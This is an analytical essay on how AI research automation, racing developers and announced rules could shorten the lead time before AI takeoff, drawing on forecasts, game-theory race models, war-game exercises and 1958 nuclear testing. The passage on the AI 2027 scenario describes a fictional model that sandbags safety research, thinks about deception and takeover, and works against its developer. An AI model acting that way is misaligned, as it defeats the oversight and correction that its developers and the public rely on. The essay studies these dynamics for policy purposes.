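# How racing developers and announced thresholds can shorten AI takeoff lead time

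## What the lead time is and how choices change it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) use their own models for a growing share of the research behind the next models. If AI comes to do most of that research, its capabilities may improve much faster than they do now. Forecasters call that period of rapid acceleration *takeoff*. Governments and companies look for warning signs of takeoff, and the *lead time* is the calendar time between such a sign and the start of takeoff.

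The sign is a *milestone*, an observable level of AI research automation that people treat as a warning. A *threshold* is a stated level of capability, computing power or automation at which a rule or commitment, set by a legislature or a company, starts to apply. The same level can be both, but a milestone alone creates no obligations. The *binding date* is the day from which developers must obey a rule, which can be long after the announcement.

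Milestones are useful because the responses that would help are slow. Testing a safeguard, passing a law or negotiating with another country usually takes months at best, so a warning has to come early enough to leave time for them. How much time it leaves depends on how people react to the warning as well as on the technology. A company that expects a restriction may hurry to pass the threshold first, and a rival government may respond to a warning by spending more. Companies may also choose to slow down.

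### How AI research could feed on itself

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought together AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts to discuss the automation of AI research and development. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes research engineers, who write and debug code, monitor experiments and assemble datasets, from research scientists, who come up with hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas get scarce computing power. Models first proved most useful for engineering, especially coding. Staff at the leading companies often use new models for this work before the public has access. One participant had used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself.

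A better model does more and better research, which produces a still better model, and the cycle repeats. Researchers call this *recursive self-improvement*. It is unclear whether it makes progress accelerate, because good ideas become harder to find once people have used up the easy ones.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, weighs those two forces against each other. AI progress comes from more computing power and from better software, which covers algorithms, data and training methods. New chip factories take years to build, but software has no such delay, so Forethought asks whether progress could accelerate through software alone, with the stock of chips fixed. It calls that outcome a software intelligence explosion. Forethought estimates that the computing power needed to train or run a language model of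 a given ability has halved about every six months. It compares gains of this kind with the growth in research effort behind them and concludes that software probably improves fast enough to overcome diminishing returns.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) presents a model centred on a quantity *r*, which is roughly how many times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of research labour. Once AI does the research, doubling the software's efficiency also doubles the labour, because the same chips can do twice as much thinking. Each doubling then takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1. In the model, each doubling takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the one before, where *p* is smaller when parallel researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for experiments.

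They estimate that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, so their range includes values on both sides of the dividing line. They also estimate that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They ran the model many times with values from these ranges and found about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Davidson and Houlden call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact figures.

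Two of the model's simplifications directly affect lead time. It holds computing power constant after full automation, and it allows no pauses in which people could catch up with developments, check that the AI is safe or assess legal risk. A company could instead choose to keep adding chips, which would make progress faster than in the model, or to stop for three months of safety tests, which would make it slower. Similarly, Forethought's earlier article describes only what happens if companies follow their short-term interests and powerful actors do not coordinate to prevent it.

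### How far automation had gone by late 2026

AI was speeding up AI research by late 2026, at least at one company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October studying internal data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of that acceleration to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain it.

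The size of the speed-up is much less certain than its existence. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust. Cruder evidence also suggested a speed-up. Anthropic had reported in June that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though it warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

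In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Capabilities grow through training compute and software, so if software alone accounts for the doubling, software progress must have sped up by more than two times, perhaps by three. Finding software improvements takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the labour multiplier is the square of the software multiplier, so a two- to threefold speed-up in software requires four to nine times the labour. The remaining ideas are also harder to find after several months at the faster pace, so Cotra roughly guesses ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times.

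The same arithmetic shows how much a company's decisions can still change the pace of progress. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, a company that halved its computing power for experiments would at first slow its software progress by about 30%, however good its automated researchers were.

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, observed that Anthropic's benchmarks showed a new and steeper trend, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026) offers a likely reason in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*: public models alone could be read as one jump followed by the old rate of progress, and the acceleration is clear only when unreleased internal models are included. Anyone watching for a milestone from outside a company may therefore see it late.

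### Why forecasters disagree about what comes next

A doubled pace of research could be the first stage of takeoff or the most that automation will deliver. Toner and colleagues found that participants at the CSET workshop often talked past one another because they had different pictures of how research works. In the explosive picture, AI first raises productivity by about 20%, then tenfold, then a thousandfold, as each gain helps clear the next obstacle. Other participants thought automation might spread just as widely but yield too little new science from the same computing power to keep progress compounding.

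Another group expected some tasks to be hard to automate and to limit the speed of the whole, an effect computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole would go only five times as fast. People may also keep discovering new kinds of work that progress requires and AI cannot yet do, in which case research might move very quickly with humans still central to it.

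New evidence may not settle the matter. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic sees a missing ability, while someone who expects fast progress sees poor software tools that will soon be fixed. When models automate a larger share of tasks, the sceptic can answer that these were the easiest tasks to specify and grade. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which counts against the sceptics. But Toner and colleagues had pointed out that a bottleneck is hard to detect before it starts to slow progress.

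How quickly AI progress will shift from human-driven to AI-driven is a separate dispute. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) considers anything from months to decades possible. Training a new leading model takes about three months, which limits how quickly AI can produce better AI, though refining an existing model takes much less time.

Recent forecasts have moved towards the short end. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, tracks a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier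 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Their original method extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that models can complete. They also conceded that this method has a serious weakness, because nobody knows what length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would.

METR's assessment made those forecasts out of date within three months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from it that AI assistance alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of that happening by November below 4%. All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would do better with only automated researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually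 all tasks before 2028. The 2027 forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so it covers only one of the paths people could choose.

With dates this close, the lead time depends heavily on the choice of milestone. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research is fully automated. In that case, a milestone set at full automation could come after the acceleration it was meant to signal. It also takes time to recognize that a threshold has been crossed. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it "plausible" that Anthropic's models of mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, nearly four months of lead time had passed before outsiders heard of it.

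### A formula for the lead time

The relation between research, pace and time fits on one line:

**lead time = research still needed ÷ average pace after the milestone**

The remaining research is measured in months of work at the pace before the warning, which is set to 1. If twelve months of research remain and the pace after the warning averages 2, takeoff begins after six months. The formula only relates these quantities and predicts nothing by itself, but it shows where human decisions can affect the lead time.

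The pace is the product of two factors. The first is AI progress, meaning how much research the available models can do and how well. The second depends on people's decisions about how much money, computing power and staff to put into research and how long to wait for safety tests. For example, if better models would make research twice as fast, and a company's precautions cut its speed by a quarter, the pace is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5.

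In practice the two parts overlap. A model speeds up research only if the company runs it on research, and running it takes chips that could otherwise serve customers. Toner and colleagues expect competitive pressure to make companies automate their work as quickly as they can, even if they dislike the consequences. A rule or an agreement might change that pressure.

A *pre-deadline rush* is extra activity that people undertake because they know a restriction is coming. As a toy example, suppose that twelve months of research at the normal pace remain at the time of the warning, and that a rule will take effect six months later, imposing safeguards without slowing research. At the normal pace, developers do six months of research before the rule takes effect and six months under it. If they work 1.5 times as fast until then, they complete nine months' worth of research in the first six months,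 leaving three months' worth to do under the rule. The lead time falls from twelve months to nine, and the part of it under the rule falls from six months to three.

The rush shortens the lead time by a quarter but halves the protected part, because every month it removes comes from the end. At twice the normal pace, nothing would be left for the rule to govern. A rule that also slows research has more to lose, as the same toy shows when the rule cuts the pace in half:

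| Toy case | Research left when the rule binds | Time under the rule | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rush, rule leaves the pace unchanged | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Rush, rule leaves the pace unchanged | 3 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| No rush, rule halves the pace | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Rush, rule halves the pace | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |

The stricter rule delays takeoff by six months if developers don't rush. A rush cancels that delay, so takeoff arrives after twelve months, as it would have with no rule and no rush.

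Real developers may not be able to rush as hard as the toy model assumes. On Cotra's assumption about labour and experiments, a company with a fixed amount of labour would need 2.25 times the computing power for experiments to make its software research 1.5 times as fast. It might get some of that by taking chips away from customers, which would cost it revenue. Adding researchers, human or automated, brings less than proportionate gains when they duplicate one another's work. But the toy model also understates the effect of rushing in one respect, because it leaves out the feedback loop. Doing research earlier can yield better models sooner, and those models then speed up the remaining research.

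### Three responses and the evidence for them

In the toy model, developers respond to an announced rule by hurrying before it binds. Evidence that this happens would be a rise in research effort between the announcement and the binding date that exceeds both the earlier trend and any rise among developers the rule does not cover. Product launches are weak evidence, since a company can bring forward a release date without doing any research sooner. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes better measures, including how a company divides its computing power, how many researchers it employs, how they spend their time, and what share of research spending goes to capital rather than labour. Companies keep most of these figures private. Past rushes in other fields can show whether people tend to behave this way, but not how much faster AI research could go.

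Rival states may also respond to a warning by spending more, loosening their own safety rules or obtaining more chips. The lead time ends at the first takeoff anywhere, so a country two years behind could double its pace for six months without shortening the lead time, unless it overtook the leader or frightened the leader into hurrying. Convincing evidence would have to show that the warning changed the rival's budgets, chips or rules, and that this change sped up progress at the frontier, neither of which can be established from speeches about winning a race.

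Voluntary slowdowns work in the opposite direction, but their effect on lead time depends on how much research the company skips and does not make up later, not on how many days the pause lasts. A company that halts one training run for a month but moves its chips and staff to other experiments may give up very little research. Chips may also keep accumulating while research is slow, and this *compute overhang* could speed up research once the slowdown ends. Competitors may carry on in the meantime.

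## Race models and exercises: what developers do when they can see who is ahead

When a warning about takeoff becomes public, developers also learn about one another. After METR published its findings on Anthropic, for example, every competitor had a better idea of how far behind it might be. Game theorists have modelled what competitors do with such knowledge, and other researchers have watched people act out the same contest in exercises. Most of this work measures how much safety developers give up to win. Takeoff comes sooner only if giving up safety also speeds up their research, and several of the models don't include that effect.

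### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can improve its chances by skimping on precautions. The model uses these quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, meaning its skill at building AI. The model draws it at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
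- µ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is large, teams usually differ so much in skill that cutting corners rarely changes who wins.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest score, capability minus safety (*c* − *s*), wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. For example, a team with capability 0.3 and no precautions scores 0.3, which beats the 0.2 scored by a team with capability 1.2 and total safety.

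For each of three states of knowledge, Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own.

In the no-information case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. "Racing to the Precipice" describes this as close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*). If that figure exceeds 1, the teams choose total safety.

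With private information, each team knows only its own capability *x* and chooses safety level *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams take more risk because they would seldom win at their current level of safety, so they have little to lose by cutting it.

With public information, every team knows every team's capability, and the leader sets its safety level *s* to Δ/*e*, up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second-best team. When *e* is 1, the runner-up gains nothing from the leader's success, so it would drop every precaution for a chance to win, and it could overtake the leader if the leader chose a safety level above Δ.

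### Two teams, with and without a view of each other

Take two teams with enmity 1 and µ = 1.5, and suppose that the stronger has capability 1.2. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Leader's safety | Disaster if the rival has 1.0 | Disaster if the rival has 0.2 | Average over all possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/2 = 0.75 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
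| Only their own | half its capability = 0.6 | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Both | its lead: 0.2 or 1 | 80% | 0% | 52% |

A leader gives up most of its safety when it can see that its rival is close, and none when it can see that its rival is far behind. In this example, knowing the rival's position makes the leader less careful whenever the rival has more than half the leader's capability.

On average, the risk doubles from 25% to 50% when teams learn their own capability. Learning the rival's capability as well adds only two points, because what they learn is sometimes reassuring. A milestone in automated research could provide both kinds of knowledge. The company learns that its methods work, and its competitors learn where they stand once the results are public.

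Public knowledge is sometimes less dangerous than private knowledge. If enmity falls to 0.5 and µ to 0.4, the chance of disaster is about 82% when teams know only their own capability and 73% when they also know their rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams always increases the danger in the no-information and public cases. They were wary of recommending secrecy because it can interfere with the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

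### What happens when luck matters

In *Racing to the Precipice* the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck in research. In their model of two states, the probability that a state wins is

**1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))**

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and an 88% chance if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns back into the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

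Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because developers have little reason to cut corners when luck will probably outweigh the advantage. Decisiveness also determines whether knowing the rival's position helps. In an example with enmity 0.9 and µ = 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was riskier than private information only when decisiveness (*m*) was above 6. Below that, two states that knew they were close quickly restored their safety, because a small lead was no longer worth much. States that knew only their own capability adjusted more slowly. The difference can be slight even in a very decisive race. With luck removed entirely, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give a risk of about 49% in both cases for the same enmity and µ.

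So a warning could affect a race by changing how decisive the race looks, as well as by showing who is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast accurately how long a bomb would take. Spending on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, reached 0.4% of US GDP by 1944. A milestone that showed a clear route to automated AI research might have a similar effect.

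In 2023 they warned that hype about rapid progress could make AI development needlessly dangerous, and cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. The forecasts of late 2026 give much less reason to think it is that far off.

The space race bears more directly on lead time. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. He then raised its priority, and the first American satellite followed in January 1958. The public demonstration appears to have sped up a rival that was only slightly behind.

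But secrecy did not prevent a race in long-range missiles. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal without showing it, and the US Air Force privately expected hundreds of Soviet missiles as early as 1959. By 1961 the United States had built 40 and the Soviet Union four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented the build-up. They chose these cases to illustrate the model, and the cases differ in many ways besides what each side knew. The cases make the mechanisms plausible but cannot show how often either one operates.

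A wide gap is also less reassuring when the rivals are bitter enemies. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a weak or only moderately hostile laggard holds back from a risky technology until it has caught up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work in which a wider gap raises the risk if enmity is high and lowers it if enmity is low.

### Short races favour careless teams

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models how the length of a race affects behaviour. A safe team needs *W* rounds of development to win. An unsafe team avoids the cost of precautions and works *v* times as fast, so it needs only *W*/*v* rounds. Teams earn a small income from intermediate products each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. An unsafe team risks a disaster that wipes out its gains, and in any round it may be caught and lose that round's income.

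They simulated a population of players who tend to copy whoever is doing well. Some players always take precautions, some never do, and some start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. In the main example, the prize is 10,000 and the income in each round is 4. If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, far more than the income. If it lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth 0.01 per round and hardly matters. When never taking precautions carried a 60% chance of disaster, the players who never took them took over in short races, and those who always took them or copied their opponent took over in long races.

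In a short race, two unsafe teams share the prize *v* times as fast as two safe teams, but they keep it only with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance of disaster. Both teams therefore do better if both are safe when (1 − *p*)*v* is below 1, which means *p* > 1 − 1/*v*.

Safe behaviour spreads through the population only at a higher level of risk, when *p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*). This is because an unsafe team takes the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. That gives it one and a half prizes across the two encounters, compared with half a prize for a safe team.

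If careless teams are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are a 33% and a 78% risk of disaster. Between them, everyone would be better off if all teams were careful, but careless teams still take over. Han and colleagues found that this zone grows when more teams take part. They conclude that below 33%, regulation would do harm by holding back useful innovation. That conclusion depends on how much harm a disaster does. In their basic model, the careless team loses only its own winnings, which fits a failed product better than a catastrophe that harms outsiders.

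A warning of imminent takeoff would lead developers to think the race is shorter than they had believed. By this model's logic, that alone could make careless conduct more attractive, even if nobody learned anything about who was ahead. The simulations don't test this change of belief because *W* stays the same throughout.

Later work in the same line studied who competes with whom and how to punish unsafe conduct. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found much less unsafe behaviour when a few developers had many connections and most had few. Their networks had about 1,000 members, so the result may not apply to the few companies at the frontier. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, found that punishing all unsafe conduct also suppressed useful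 innovation where the risk was low. Punishing it only where teams had made a voluntary commitment reduced unsafe conduct without suppressing that innovation.

None of these models includes a rule that developers know will start on a future date, so they cannot show developers rushing to act before it starts. Rushing benefits a developer only if acting early lets it avoid some of the rule's burden.

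### Does less safety mean less lead time?

*Racing to the Precipice* doesn't model how long the race takes. Its scores only rank the teams to determine the winner. In the two-team example, the leader's score rises from 0.45 when neither team has any information to 1.0 when the leader can see that its rival is close, but this doesn't mean the leader moves twice as fast. If the scores did measure speed, public knowledge could also lengthen the lead time, because the leader's score drops to 0.2 when it can see that its rival is far behind.

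The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise gives the chance of winning but no date. It fixes each state's research capability at the start, on the grounds that such races are too short for states to expand their budgets much. The assumption rules out one of the main ways a rival could respond to a warning. It also fits poorly with their own account of the Manhattan Project, in which spending rose sharply once success looked likely.

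Han and colleagues assume that unsafe teams develop AI faster, so their results provide no evidence that they do. If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, a race that would take twelve months takes eight. But the paper also points out that unsafe conduct might lengthen the race, for instance by damaging people's trust in AI. In the twelve-month example, an accident that halted work for more than four months would make the race longer than if the teams had been safe.

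How much time a company saves depends mainly on which precautions it drops. If it would normally stop for three months of tests before using a new model for research, skipping the tests brings the remaining research forward by three months. If it instead moves chips from safety work to experiments, and so has 10% more computing power for experiments, its software research goes about 5% faster, on Cotra's assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. That takes roughly two and a half weeks off a year's work. Switching off a monitor that runs alongside the research may save no time.

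Which developer cuts corners also matters, because a laggard that rushes may not bring the first takeoff any closer. When developers can see who is ahead, the worry is that the leader is the one that responds by cutting corners.

### People in the role of racing developers

In the role-playing exercise Intelligence Rising, people argue about what to do, whereas the teams in the models calculate their best choice or copy a successful neighbour. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, reviewed 43 games they had run between September 2020 and July 2024. Two of the four teams play the US and Chinese governments, and the other two play technology companies. In each turn, which covers two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort without knowing what the others will do. It may keep its choices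 secret. A facilitator then works out the results, partly by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and a final roll usually decides whether it is safe.

When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. Those close to the finish tended either to ignore safety until the very end or to press governments to pay for it. No team delayed the final deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. The players knew of the risks. In at least ten games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 more than half were training to do so.

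Some teams did pause before they reached the most advanced AI, and those games often ended better. This resembles the contrast between long and short races in Han and colleagues' model, since players found it easier to hold back while the prize was still distant. The pauses may not have caused the better endings, because teams that can agree on a pause may already trust one another enough to avoid a war or a reckless deployment. Gruetzemacher and colleagues themselves call these cautious approaches "perhaps less realistic".

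Teams rarely agreed to slow down, and they often broke the agreements they did make. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events, so a team that believed its lead was private could discover late in the game that a rival had caught up. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it finishing.

These findings have serious limits as evidence about real developers. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and they had often compared notes. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The victory conditions reward finishing, so some racing is built into the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also don't report how often companies raced when research was secret, which is the comparison needed to test the effect of public information.

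The games are even weaker evidence of how long a real race would last. Each turn covers two years whatever the players do, and the designers deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected it to be. Games like these are better for finding responses that a model leaves out, such as theft, sabotage and broken agreements, than for estimating how likely those responses are.

### The choice at the centre of *AI 2027*

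*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, puts a fictional company in much the same position as the leader in the public-information case. OpenBrain, the leading American developer, is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027, OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is speeding up the company's algorithmic progress about fiftyfold.

Then the company finds signs that Agent-4 is working against it. Agent-4 does better on some safety research when researchers add noise to the model, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Tools that read its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and AI takeover. The safety team wants to replace Agent-4 with an older model while they investigate. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public backlash, the US government sets up a committee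 of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain.

Worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that trusting Agent-4 could lead to an AI takeover. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would sacrifice the American lead, unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive proposes extra training and monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. The scenario then splits into two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on, and AI that is far better than people at every cognitive task arrives in December, about two months later. In the slowdown ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down.

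A short pause may be less dangerous for OpenBrain than the main argument against stopping suggests, which is that DeepCent is only two months behind. DeepCent is working at about half OpenBrain's pace, mostly because it has fewer chips, and the scenario expects the gap to widen. DeepCent would probably need more than two months to reach OpenBrain's current position, so OpenBrain could investigate briefly without losing its lead.

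The choice also comes very late. In the scenario, AI can do the work of the best human coders in March, and by June overall progress is five times its normal pace. Takeoff has begun by October, so the committee can affect how it unfolds but can no longer add to the lead time. The time to do that would have been the spring, when the President's advisers knew that much more capable AI was probably imminent but disagreed about what it meant.

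Neither ending is evidence of what a real committee would choose. The writers repeatedly asked what would happen next, starting over many times until they had a plausible story. They finished the race ending first, then wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control. They think slowing down is the better choice at that point, but do not recommend everything that follows from it. They also ran tabletop exercises during the research, which they say made their thinking more concrete, but that doesn't show how often players chose to slow down.

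A later variant, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two strong rivals, each only one month behind. If a month of lead counts as a fixed amount of capability, the formula in *Racing to the Precipice* implies that a leader already cutting corners would halve its safety when its lead shrank from two months to one.

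## Rushes before a known deadline: nuclear tests, logging and AI chips

The race models leave out rules announced in advance, but people outside AI research have faced many such rules, and there is good evidence of how some of them responded. American weapons scientists had ten weeks' warning of a halt to nuclear tests in 1958. Forest owners in North Carolina knew that a protected woodpecker might settle on their land. Since 2022, Chinese technology companies have bought chips knowing that the United States might soon restrict those chips.

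### When hurrying pays

Acting early pays when

**added chance of finishing in time × gain from finishing in time > cost of hurrying**

The gain from rushing is how much more the work is worth if it is finished by the date the rule takes effect than if it is finished later. The gain is large if the rule spares things that already exist, as the legacy exemptions in some AI laws do. If the rule treats old and new alike, the only gain is what people can earn before it takes effect.

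The added chance is the chance of finishing in time with a rush minus the chance of finishing in time without one. A company that would finish a month early anyway, or miss the date whatever it does, gains nothing by hurrying. The pressure to rush is mostly on companies that would otherwise narrowly miss the date.

The cost of rushing is the overtime, the poorer work and whatever else people give up by acting too soon. Suppose finishing in time is worth $100 million to a company, and a rush would raise its chance of doing so from 30% to 70%. The rush is then worth up to $40 million. If the company thinks there is only a 50% chance that the rule will ever take effect, the rush is worth up to $20 million.

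Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, derived a condition of this kind for a forest owner whose land might attract a protected species:

**γδ(*B*<sub>D</sub> − *B*<sub>A</sub>) > *C*<sub>D</sub>**

Here γ is the chance that the species moves in, and δ is the chance that the government then detects it. *B*<sub>D</sub> is the value of the timber, *B*<sub>A</sub> is what the owner could still earn from the land under restrictions, and *C*<sub>D</sub> is the loss from cutting the trees before the best age. Cutting now eliminates the risk, so the added chance is γδ. If the government gets better at detecting the species, δ rises and more owners have a reason to cut early.

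### Nuclear tests before the 1958 moratorium

On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend nuclear weapons tests for a year, once talks with the Soviet Union began on 31 October. Meade's *Hardtack I* recounts that the suspension could continue from year to year if there was progress towards disarmament. The American laboratories had just finished Hardtack I, a series of 35 tests in the Pacific. They had until the end of October to test anything else.

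The United States fired 37 more shots in Nevada in a series called Hardtack II. *Operation Hardtack II, 1958*, the official history by Ponton, Rohrer and colleagues (1982), gives a date for each shot. Eight were in September and 29 in October. Seventeen came in the last nine days, including four on 22 October.

| Test series | Dates | Tests | Tests per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, Hardtack I | 28 April–18 August 1958 | 35 | 9 |
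| American, Hardtack II, first part | 12–30 September 1958 | 8 | 13 |
| American, Hardtack II, second part | 1–30 October 1958 | 29 | 29 |
| Soviet, autumn series | 30 September–25 October 1958 | 19 | 22 |
| Soviet, after the quiet period | 65 days from 1 September 1961 | 45 | 21 |

The American rate tripled between the Pacific series and October, but the October tests were much smaller. Hardtack I, in the Pacific, released 35.6 megatons, while Hardtack II, in Nevada, released 45.8 kilotons, almost 800 times less. Eighteen of the Nevada shots were safety tests, in which staff set off a weapon's conventional explosive to check that an accident would not start a significant nuclear reaction. Firing a small device in a Nevada shaft takes far less preparation than firing a hydrogen bomb on a Pacific atoll.

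Some of the Nevada tests would also have happened without the announcement. In *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission*, McCone (1958) asked Eisenhower to approve nine nuclear shots and up to seven safety tests. The Commission, which developed American nuclear weapons, had already planned six of the nine shots for that autumn. Eisenhower agreed on 29 August. The Commission later won approval for 15 nuclear shots, one in reserve and 10 to 12 safety tests, and eventually fired 19 nuclear shots and 18 safety tests.

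So roughly 13 of the 19 weapons tests were added after the announcement. It is harder to tell how many of the safety tests were added, because Eisenhower had approved an unspecified number of them in June, for the Commission to carry out as needed during the year.

There is unusually direct evidence that the expected suspension led to the added tests. McCone explained that the Commission and the Defense Department had reviewed their needs "in light of the anticipated test suspension" and had chosen essential shots that could be ready by 31 October. Commissioners also knew the benefit of meeting the deadline, because they had heard during the planning of Hardtack that any device left untested would reach the stockpile at least two years late.

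The rush began well before August, which makes it harder to measure. A quarterly report by the Atomic Energy Commission describes work on very light hydrogen weapons planned for a later test series. The Commission moved this work into Hardtack I at short notice because a suspension of testing seemed possible. The Livermore laboratory started on one such device in the spring of 1958 and tested it in July at a weight of 218 pounds.

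Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Hardtack II* dates the pressure to late 1957, when the laboratories began asking for an unprecedented number of tests. The Pacific series is therefore a poor baseline for normal activity, and the jump from 9 tests a month to 29 excludes any rushing that had already happened. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* (1997) counts 77 American tests in 1958, more than in the three previous record years combined. It attributes the burst partly to the coming moratorium and partly to an arms race that was accelerating anyway.

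Eisenhower could also limit the rush, because the laboratories needed his permission for every test series. He and McCone decided against a high-yield missile test in the Pacific that the Defense Department had wanted. Landowners and companies, by contrast, don't usually need the regulator's approval to hurry.

Many of the hurried tests failed. In a safety test on 12 September, a Los Alamos design produced a larger nuclear reaction than it should have, and repeat tests on 17 and 21 September also showed it was unsafe. A similar device, expected to yield 9 to 15 kilotons, yielded only 2 on 29 September, and another yielded 1.4 on 13 October. The laboratory finally got a satisfactory result of 6 kilotons on 22 October. The last device of the series, Adams, hung armed beneath a balloon while staff waited for the weather to improve. They lowered and disarmed it shortly after midnight because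 they had run out of time.

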